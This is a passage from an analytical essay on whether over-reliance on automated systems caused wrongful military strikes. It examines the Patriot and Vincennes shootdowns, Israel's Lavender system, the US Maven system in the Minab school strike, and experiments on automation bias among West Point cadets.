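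Even so, trust explains only part of the Tornado's loss. It helps explain why the Patriot crew did not wait, but not why a missile symbol appeared or why the aircraft failed to identify itself. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, and trust in the system comes up under only one of them, firing doctrine and training. The others include the broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the faulty IFF and a flight route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' locations. The board also concluded that a Mode 4 IFF reply from the aircraft would have prevented the engagement.

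The crew had already tried IFF and had no data link, so even if they had doubted the symbol, they could have done little except wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real missile might have killed them. If they considered shooting down a friendly aircraft and being killed themselves equally bad, firing was the better choice as long as they thought the symbol was more likely right than wrong, and the Army had taught them that it was right. It seems fairer to say that the Army over-relied on Patriot and that the crew followed their training.

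"Too much trust" describes the F/A-18 case even less well. The tactical director may have believed the false track was real, but he did not intend to shoot at it yet. He misunderstood what the system would do when a launcher became ready. Training him to doubt the system's classifications would not necessarily have corrected that mistake, but an on-screen warning that readying a launcher would cause an immediate launch might have.

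The remedy depends on this diagnosis. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Ding doubts that even more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information to overrule the system. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment.

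Control can also become too tight. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this left Patriot effectively unable to fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no visible harm.

### What Aegis showed about Iran Air 655

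On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes after the crew detected the airliner, the ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people aboard.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as evidence that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation does not support that description. Its findings and the reviews by senior officers appear in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

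Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired from nine miles away. The main radar system recorded only one identification signal from it, code 6760 in Mode III. Civil aircraft use that mode, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that Iranian military aircraft were known to use it too. The aircraft was also inside a civil air corridor, three or four miles from the centre line.

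All of this was consistent with an airliner, but Aegis did not combine the data to identify the contact as one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked; people had to make that judgment. He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was *not* an F-14 fighter. Crowe was defending the crew and the ship's equipment, so his opinions on blame need some caution, but he is a reasonable witness on what Aegis was built to do. The accurate version of the claim is that Aegis recorded correct data about the airliner and the crew misreported some of it.

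The label "F-14" came from the crew. Early in the flight, a console separate from the main radar picked up a military IFF signal, Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the console at the airfield and had to adjust its range by hand to follow the contact. He attributed the signal to the aircraft that had just taken off and announced an F-14. The crew entered this identification in Aegis, where anyone who later checked the contact's identity could see the mistaken label.

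According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the anti-air warfare coordinator did have a sailor check the published schedule for the flight. The sailor didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The most puzzling error concerned altitude. In about the last minute, the officer's assistant who relayed tactical information reported repeatedly, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had the same reading on his console but passed on the report without looking. He later explained that he had worked with these people, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them".

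Nobody can say how much this mattered. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Crowe thought the altitude probably hadn't determined the decision to fire, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

The misreading has several possible explanations. Navy medical specialists suggested stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. Later writers emphasized the displays more. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing whether a contact was rising or falling. Without one, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. The large screens that the captain used did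 not show altitude in real time.

Ding also recounts a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway. The airliner first had the track number 4474, but Aegis may have automatically changed it to 4131 and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. The evidence doesn't settle whether this happened, but if it did, part of the crew's error came from *believing* the computer.

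The popular account, in which the men failed and the machine did not, predates the published report. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* gave that account in August 1988, based on leaked findings.

### Side by side

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the system** | An incoming anti-radiation missile | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A climbing aircraft, with an "F-14" label from the crew |
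| **Misleading signal** | No IFF reply | Interference between radars | A military IFF code, probably from another aircraft |
| **Human action** | Fired, as trained | Readied launchers, not expecting a launch | Reported a descent, then fired |
| **Nearest description** | Commission error | Mistake about the system's mode | Misreading of accurate data |

Only the Tornado shootdown fits one of the usual categories of reliance, and even there the crew checked first. The Vincennes shootdown was not strictly a case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave the crew no correct identification to reject. The adviser who failed to look at his console trusted his colleagues too much, and there is little sign that he distrusted the computer.

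In both the Tornado and the airliner shootdowns, the people in charge also had roughly a minute for the final decision, and their organisation's rules already favoured a judgement of "hostile". For the Tornado, those rules were Patriot's broad classification criteria. On the Vincennes, crews were under standing guidance to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist moved to correct afterwards. Telling Patriot crews to trust their machine less and Aegis crews to trust theirs more would have left these rules in place. Better identification and clearer displays could have helped both crews.

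### What an inquiry can find out, and what needs an experiment

An accident inquiry can uncover causes that nobody thought to test. An experimenter studying trust in Patriot would probably not have included a power failure that the cockpit did not display, or communications equipment delayed in transit. The RAF board found both because it worked backwards from an actual shootdown, using the wreckage and a data recorder. Real accidents also involve fear and fatigue that a laboratory cannot ethically reproduce.

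Recorded data can also correct witnesses. The Vincennes crew told their superiors after the engagement that the aircraft had been descending, and only the tapes showed that it had not. Without the tapes, investigators might have concluded that the airliner had behaved like an attacker.

But inquiries follow disasters and usually have no comparison group. The boards could not say how often crews with the same training had questioned a false track and held their fire, because such cases rarely lead to an investigation. Their statements about what would have happened otherwise are expert judgments. An inquiry's findings are also limited by the questions it asks. Ding counts more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page Vincennes report and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

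Experiments could measure the separate effects of some of these causes, which no inquiry into a single accident can do. Researchers could show the Tornado's track to 60 Patriot crews in a simulator, half of whom had practised with false alarms, and compare how many in each half fired. They would also need to include tracks of real missiles, since a crew that never fires would make no mistakes with the Tornado. Similarly, they could give half of a group of Aegis crews an arrow showing whether a contact was climbing or descending.

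The results of a test-range experiment would depend on what the crews expected. Congressional auditors found that threats in the Navy's Aegis tests came only from a predictable area, and that crews could tell an attack was about to begin from events such as aircraft leaving the test area. The crew of the Vincennes also expected an attack, after intelligence warnings about the holiday weekend, but the aircraft on their radar was an airliner running 27 minutes late.

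## Did over-reliance on AI cause wrongful strikes in Gaza and Iran?

The public record on Gaza and Iran is thinner than the record on the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns, where investigators had recorded data and their governments published much of what they found. The most important claims about Gaza and Iran come from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and neither the Israeli nor the US military has released logs that could confirm them. These accounts are fairly strong evidence that both armed forces checked targets too little, but weaker evidence that they did so because they trusted software.

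### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used at least two systems to propose targets in Gaza: the Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which marks people. The Israeli military has discussed the Gospel openly, and in late 2023 it described the system on its website as a tool that gives an analyst a recommendation, with the aim that it completely match the analyst's own identification. That is an odd aim if the analyst's review is meant to be a safeguard, because a complete match could mean either that the machine was excellent or that the analyst had stopped forming an independent view.

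Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (April 2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, intelligence staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

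Checking 37,000 names once, at 20 seconds each, would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants, though the officers did not claim that the army attacked everyone listed. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these errors, even if the check took five minutes instead of 20 seconds, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men too.

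The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to accept as it stands, because in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence had described using machine learning to find people who resembled known militants. But the lecture doesn't show how long anyone spent on a name after October 2023. The figures of 20 seconds, 37,000 names and 90% come only from the unnamed officers.

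### What commanders had agreed to accept

Even if the officers' account is right, it may not describe automation bias. In that account, the army had measured the error rate, knew it was about 10%, and told its staff to go ahead. By the rule given earlier for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, accepting every name at 90% accuracy makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Anyone who gives more weight than that to a civilian's life will call this over-reliance. But an officer whose trust in Lavender exactly matched its accuracy could have approved the same list, so the disagreement is about how much commanders value civilian lives.

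One officer told the Guardian that a statistical method was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious concern about relying on human judgment, but it doesn't show that the method was good enough.

Commanders also limited how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant in the first weeks of the war, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, which the Washington Post published in December 2024, also reported a limit of about 15 for a low-ranking Hamas member, far above what the military had accepted in earlier fighting. On this reading, the limits commanders set affected the death toll more than any software error did.

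Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 100 strikes on men whom Lavender has marked, that each strike kills 15 bystanders, and that 10 of the men were wrongly marked. The strikes kill 1,510 people who are not militants. If Lavender had made no mistakes, the army would not have carried out 10 of the strikes, and 10 men and 150 bystanders would have lived, but the other 1,350 bystanders would still have died.

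Lavender may still have contributed to those 1,350 deaths. According to Abraham's sources, the army had previously reserved this kind of targeting for senior militants, whom staff researched one by one. A generous limit for junior militants would have had much less effect if nobody could find thousands of them. Shereshevsky makes a similar argument about the capacity to produce targets, but his experiment on Israeli personnel looked for automation bias and did not test that argument.

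### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The US-Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. US Central Command, which ran the American side, prepared its targets in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir.

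Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data on one screen. Officials told Bloomberg that it now sits between the analysts who supply intelligence and the lawyers and commanders who review targets (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and working out how each one served the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

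Albergotti (2026) explains in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the software can also suggest targets and help staff compare ways of striking them, including the fuel and munitions each would need. He describes a modest role for Claude, Anthropic's language model, which scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts might be compatible if people have used "Claude" loosely to mean the whole of Maven. If they are not, it matters which is right, because a bad summary can hide a fact about a target that people chose, whereas bad suggestions can lead them to consider new targets.

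### How a school reached the target list

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which US records listed as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

The school had once been part of the military compound next door. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard, according to *CNN* (2026), a summary of the network's reporting by the Greek news site Sofokleous10.

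At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

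Central Command officers created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to press reports that Human Rights Watch (2026) cited within two weeks of the strike. The outdated entry then went into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's output recommended the site for the first day.

At least one safeguard seems to have partly worked. Three sources told CNN that the target-development system carried warnings that some of its intelligence was years old and needed checking again. A flagged site could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior officers gave it. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). Analysts had not managed to update every record in time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal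 school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that they had started with mobile and more threatening targets, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified.

That order of work is sensible for locating targets, because a missile launcher may have moved since yesterday and a building has not. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct.

Reports of the death toll differ, and some may have confused figures from other reports. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International, cited by Straight Arrow News, counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* attributes the same numbers to the local prosecutor. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, but Tehran Times gives 168 as the total for pupils, staff and relatives, as does the Iranian broadcaster Press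 TV, cited in Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). A letter from US senators, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), refers to reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children.

### Blaming people, blaming software

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, said in March that humans were to blame. The Minab compound was a *deliberate target*, meaning one that staff select and study in advance. It had probably been on a list that the United States had built up over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, they said, so no algorithm had to recognise the compound. (Maven's uneven accuracy at recognising objects, whatever its importance elsewhere, therefore probably does not explain this strike.)

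They also thought AI might have prevented the strike. Human reviewers normally check such targets in the last day or two before a strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the new walls and entrance in this case. Nobody has said publicly whether the reviewers asked for this comparison. An internet search would also have turned up the school.

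Six months later, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a different emphasis, describing a series of failures: old intelligence, a compressed timetable, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on the AI in Maven. Some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

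All three groups could be right. The software may have done what its maker promised, and people may have been to blame for the error. Part of their error may have been relying on the software for something it did not do. "Humans, not AI" is a good answer to the claim that a machine chose to bomb a school, but not to the charge of over-reliance, which is a charge against the people and organisations using the machine.

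If the officials are right about what staff expected, the failure was an omission error, because people took the absence of an alert to mean that the record was sound. The students in Skitka's study did much the same when their aid gave no alert.

According to CNN's sources, a system issued a correct warning and senior officers set it aside, which is close to the opposite of over-reliance. The officers wanted targets quickly, and nobody has suggested that they distrusted the warnings, so "algorithm aversion" is probably the wrong label.

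The two accounts could both be true if they describe different people. An officer might have approved the flagged record early on, after which it appeared in Maven without its warning and staff later in the process took it to be current. This is a guess, because no public account shows what anyone's screen displayed. If it is correct, the officer ignored a warning, and the later staff trusted the record too much because they saw no warning on it. Telling everyone to trust computers less would have made the first problem worse.

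The warnings may also have been too common to be much use. Aydogan writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If, say, 600 of the first 1,000 records carried a warning, the one on the Minab record would have given a commander little reason to single it out. Rechecking all 600 at an hour each would have taken 75 people one working day, which is a lot to ask on the eve of a war but not of a command with weeks to prepare.

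### Old data on a new screen

Old data is a different problem from bad machine advice. If an image classifier labels a school bus in a current picture as a missile launcher, a person who looks at the same picture may see the mistake. At Minab the imagery in the system was out of date (seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites), so Maven could have processed the record without error and still recommended the school as a target.

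A staff officer using a paper list copied from the same database would have made the same mistake. Armies bombed places based on outdated intelligence long before they used AI, so the error alone is not evidence of over-reliance on AI.

The display could have contributed in two ways. First, it could have made old facts look new. Someone reading a yellowed paper file with a date stamp is likely to wonder when it was last checked. On a screen that merges 150 sources, some of them live, a decade-old entry can look just like one from that morning unless the designers show its age. Users who know that the system is fast and generally up to date may assume that every item on it is current.

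The other way is by making one source look like several. If an officer doubts a recommendation and checks it against the target record it was based on, the check will always succeed because it uses the same evidence. A real check requires something from outside the system, such as a fresh satellite image or a phone call to the analyst responsible for the area. The Intercept (2026) reported that normal practice is to corroborate a target with other intelligence and to assess the target and the civilians around it as near to real time as possible.

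More accurate AI working from the same record would not have fixed this. Two smaller changes might have fixed it: connecting the analyst's tool to the database, and blocking any fixed target that nobody has looked at for, say, a year. Shorter lists would also help, because each entry needs upkeep.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. It seems worth having, but some staff wrongly expected the software to catch outdated records even before this check was added. Now they have a reason to expect it, and they may stop looking for the outdated records that the check misses.

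### The evidence that would settle it

To show over-reliance, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers could see, how long they looked, how often they rejected the machine's recommendations and how often the machine was right. The officers' accounts provide some of this information for Lavender, but almost all of it is missing for Minab.

| Evidence | Lavender | Minab |
|---|---|---|
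| **What reviewers could see** | Partly described by unnamed officers | Unnamed sources report warnings, but not on whose screens |
| **Time spent on each target** | About 20 seconds, from unnamed officers | Unpublished |
| **Share of targets rejected** | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Accuracy of the list** | About 90%, from unnamed officers describing an internal check | Unpublished |
| **Results of similar staff without the software** | Unpublished | Unpublished |

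The comparison in the last row would be the most informative, since Central Command has planned strikes both with and without Maven. If its staff caught outdated entries more often when they built lists by hand, with the same time per target, that would strongly support the officials' charge of over-reliance. If they missed just as many, the timetable and the database would be enough to explain the strike.

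Some of the missing evidence exists. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual post-strike review, according to Cohen's sources, and the results pointed to the United States. By early July, commanders had not ordered the third stage, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it because the case needed a body independent of the agencies involved. The investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see their accounts, so commanders still attacking Iran could not easily learn from them.

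The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was near its end. According to Stewart and Zengerle (2026), he called it "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. However, satellite images show that a fence had separated the school from the base for years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that by October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The report was still unpublished in November, according to the Lebanese site Lebanon24's summary of an account in The Atlantic.

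A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send its final investigation report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon has kept saying that the investigation is ongoing, so the 30-day period might never begin.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the strike was a war crime. Its 18-page report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Iran has since begun legal action in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A court could find that the attackers failed to verify their target without having to decide how much they trusted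 Maven, because the duty to verify is the same whether software or people drew up the target list.

Even a full report on Minab would cover only one strike. As of late May, the Minab investigation was still the only formal civilian-casualty investigation Central Command had opened, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The article also cites a New York Times count of 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities hit or damaged since the war began. To estimate how often reliance on Maven led to a wrongful strike, investigators would have to draw a random sample from all 13,000 targets, including those nobody has complained about.

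## Do soldiers follow wrong machine advice in experiments?

In an experiment, unlike in the record on Gaza and Iran, researchers know which recommendations are wrong and can ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. Kahn and colleagues describe their study of West Point cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians did. In a larger study, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI system than from human officers. Both results count against the idea that soldiers simply defer to machines, but the cadets' result is based on 20 mistakes, and the Israeli study may not have included any wrong advice.

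### Ten aircraft and an adviser

The cadets did a task that Horowitz and Kahn had already given to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practise on five pictures, with no time limit and feedback after each one. Then they classify ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly hidden. The last five are harder, and some have one feature completely hidden.

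After participants give a first answer, they usually see one from an adviser, which is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that the adviser either has "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still undergoing it. They also see their first answer again, and can then keep or change it. In about one round in nine there is no advice, and the first answer stands.

The experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time, no better than guessing at random between two possible answers. Participants could not discover this because they got no feedback during these ten rounds.

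The design can detect commission errors but not omission errors, because an adviser who was present always gave an answer.

### Two rates for the same mistakes

Kahn and colleagues recruited West Point cadets in May 2025 through an international relations course that every cadet has to take. They invited 529, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

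To measure automation bias, the researchers used only rounds with an AI adviser and easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice. They report that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. A statistical model later in the paper estimates the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. Both sets of figures count mostly the same mistakes but divide them by different totals.

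| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice rounds, if these were half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Modelled rate on wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower figures include rounds in which the advice was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. Removing those rounds roughly doubles both rates. The small remaining difference is unsurprising, because the model also adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, and leaves out rounds that are missing any of this information.

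The higher pair of figures is the better measure of how often people follow wrong advice. The model's 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. Still, 20 mistakes is a small number, and a few careless cadets could have made most of them. The model allows for one person making several mistakes, but the paper's simpler comparison of 3.9% with 9.0% does not.

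### A comparison with people who were guessing

In the practice rounds, with unlimited time and nothing hidden, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The civilians classified 52% correctly, and would have scored about 50% by guessing. The full public sample did about the same, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five. Many of these people had apparently not learned the task, or were not trying.

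Always following the adviser would have lowered a cadet's accuracy much more than a civilian's. The task had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the adviser disagreed, one of them was right. If the adviser is right at random half the time, its chance of being right in a disagreement equals the participant's own error rate, which was 23% for cadets and 48% for civilians, based on their practice scores. A cadet who always followed the adviser would therefore have dropped from 77% to 50% correct, and a civilian from 52% to 50%.

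The civilians therefore had almost nothing to lose by following the advice. They didn't know that the adviser was no more accurate than a coin flip, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Kahn and colleagues exclude the harder pictures because participants could not verify the advice. The same reasoning applies to participants who cannot do the task even with the easier pictures.

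The researchers have a partial answer. In their model, practice scores made no significant difference, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained large after accounting for them. But a score based on five pictures is a crude measure of skill, since each picture moves it by 20 percentage points. Skill did seem to matter in the full public sample, where Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score. Skill probably explains part of the gap between cadets and civilians, but it is hard to say how much.

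The public was also surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and in between many people became used to chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is sound, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, while the experiment is about their willingness to take advice from AI. The researchers also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must be due to the later date of their survey.

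The civilians also came from nine countries, including China and Russia. If each country supplied an equal share, fewer than 80 of the 702 were American. The published model does not adjust for country. A survey of students at ordinary American universities in 2025 would have removed the differences in date and country, making it easier to attribute any remaining gap to West Point.

### When is keeping an answer a rejection?

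Kahn and colleagues also report how often people rejected right advice, which they call algorithm aversion. The rate was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

These rates are suspiciously high. The cadets should have received right advice in about half of their 516 rounds, or 258. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice. It is much more likely that the count includes cadets who already agreed with the machine. The researchers define following advice as *changing* one's answer to match it. Under that definition, a cadet who answers "enemy", receives the correct advice "enemy" and keeps the same answer has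 rejected the advice.

The paper does not say outright that it counted these cases, but the totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI adviser, which gives about 524. Counting only the disagreements would have produced much smaller totals.

A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice. They would then already have agreed with the machine in about 199 of the 258 rounds with right advice. In the other 59, their first answers would have been wrong, and they rejected the advice in about 30. They therefore accepted right advice about half the time when they needed it. By the same method, they started with the right answer and received wrong advice in about 199 other rounds, and changed their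 answer in 20 of them, or 10%.

On these estimates the cadets did rather well, since they followed right advice about five times as readily as wrong advice. Because the aversion rate was mistaken, the researchers may have missed the best evidence for their own view that cadets are well calibrated. But the estimate depends heavily on how often the cadets' first answers were right. If they were right 85% of the time, the cadets rejected about a quarter of the right advice in disputes. If they were right 70% of the time, the cadets rejected more than 60% of it.

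Applying the method to the civilians shows that practice scores can be a poor guide. If the civilians' first answers were right 52% of the time, as in practice, they would have accepted about 20% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice when it contradicted those answers. There is no obvious reason why anyone would prefer wrong advice. If their first answers were instead right about 65% of the time, both rates would be about 28%, as expected of people who couldn't tell good advice from bad. The civilians may have improved with practice.

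The experiment recorded every first answer, so the researchers could recalculate both rates using only the rounds in which the participant and the machine disagreed. Until they do, the published 44% and 45% are very weak evidence about algorithm aversion, and there is no firm basis for the claim that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

### Stubborn or well calibrated?

The recalculation also matters because cadets changed their answers less often than civilians, whatever kind of adviser they had. A participant who never changed an answer would score as having no automation bias, but would also have ignored all the good advice. So a low rate of following wrong advice doesn't show whether participants judged the advice carefully or were just stubborn.

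Kahn and colleagues offer some other evidence that the cadets were careful. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The matched civilians hardly responded to this difference, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text, 14% against 6.5% for cadets and 23% against 11.6% for civilians, without explaining why. The ratio between the groups is similar either way.)

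In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and their reliance was not calibrated to accuracy. It makes sense for officers to give more weight to a tested system, but if they believe such claims, the claims need to be true.

The cadets' opinions of AI may be another reason for their reluctance. Their overall trust score was close to the civilians', but their answers to individual questions differed a good deal. The cadets were more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by about 7 points. People who start out thinking that humans are at least as accurate have less reason to change an answer when an algorithm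 disagrees, whether or not they check the picture again.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn expected deference to AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. They theorized that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little become overconfident in it (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and people who know a lot understand its limits. They scored respondents on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, and examined how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The predicted rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

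The rise from 20% to 25% shows somewhat more deference in the middle of the scale. It doesn't show that the extra deference was a mistake, because these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

The fall at the top is also weaker than it looks. In the model, a person's index score *x* adds

$$1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

to the log-odds of changing an answer (the logarithm of the chance of changing divided by the chance of not changing). Starting from 20% at *x* = 0, this formula gives 16% at *x* = 1. But the highest score in the paper's summary of the sample is 0.86, and there the formula gives about 19%. The 16% seems to belong to a respondent who did not exist. Among real respondents, the model predicts that the best informed changed their answers nearly as often as the least informed.

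The location of the peak is also unclear. The raw averages peak at a score of about 0.2, near that of the average respondent. The formula peaks at 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, which is higher than at least three quarters of the sample scored. Either way, the people most inclined to defer had modest scores in absolute terms but were not unusually ignorant compared with the other respondents.

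A result in Horowitz and Kahn's appendix is more informative about calibration. They looked at people who had done poorly in practice, and at the changes of answer that either fixed a mistake or introduced one. Only about half of these changes were improvements among people with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people choose which advice to take, even if it has little effect on how much they take. The 70% figure may be imprecise, though, because very few respondents scored near the top of the index.

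The curve certainly doesn't predict that the cadets would defer less, so it can't explain their results in the same way. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the index, compared with 0.25 for the civilians, and Kahn and colleagues argue that this places them further along the curve towards good calibration. But on the earlier study's formula, deference peaks at almost exactly 0.41. The reweighting makes the two scores only roughly comparable.

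The cadets' data do not support the explanation either. Once the model accounted for whether participants were cadets or civilians, neither their background in AI nor their trust in it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. If West Point made a difference, the reason may be how it selects students, its general training in decision-making, or a habit of taking assigned tasks seriously. Kahn and colleagues accept that their study cannot identify the cause, and cadets were not randomly assigned to receive AI training.

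### Approving a strike

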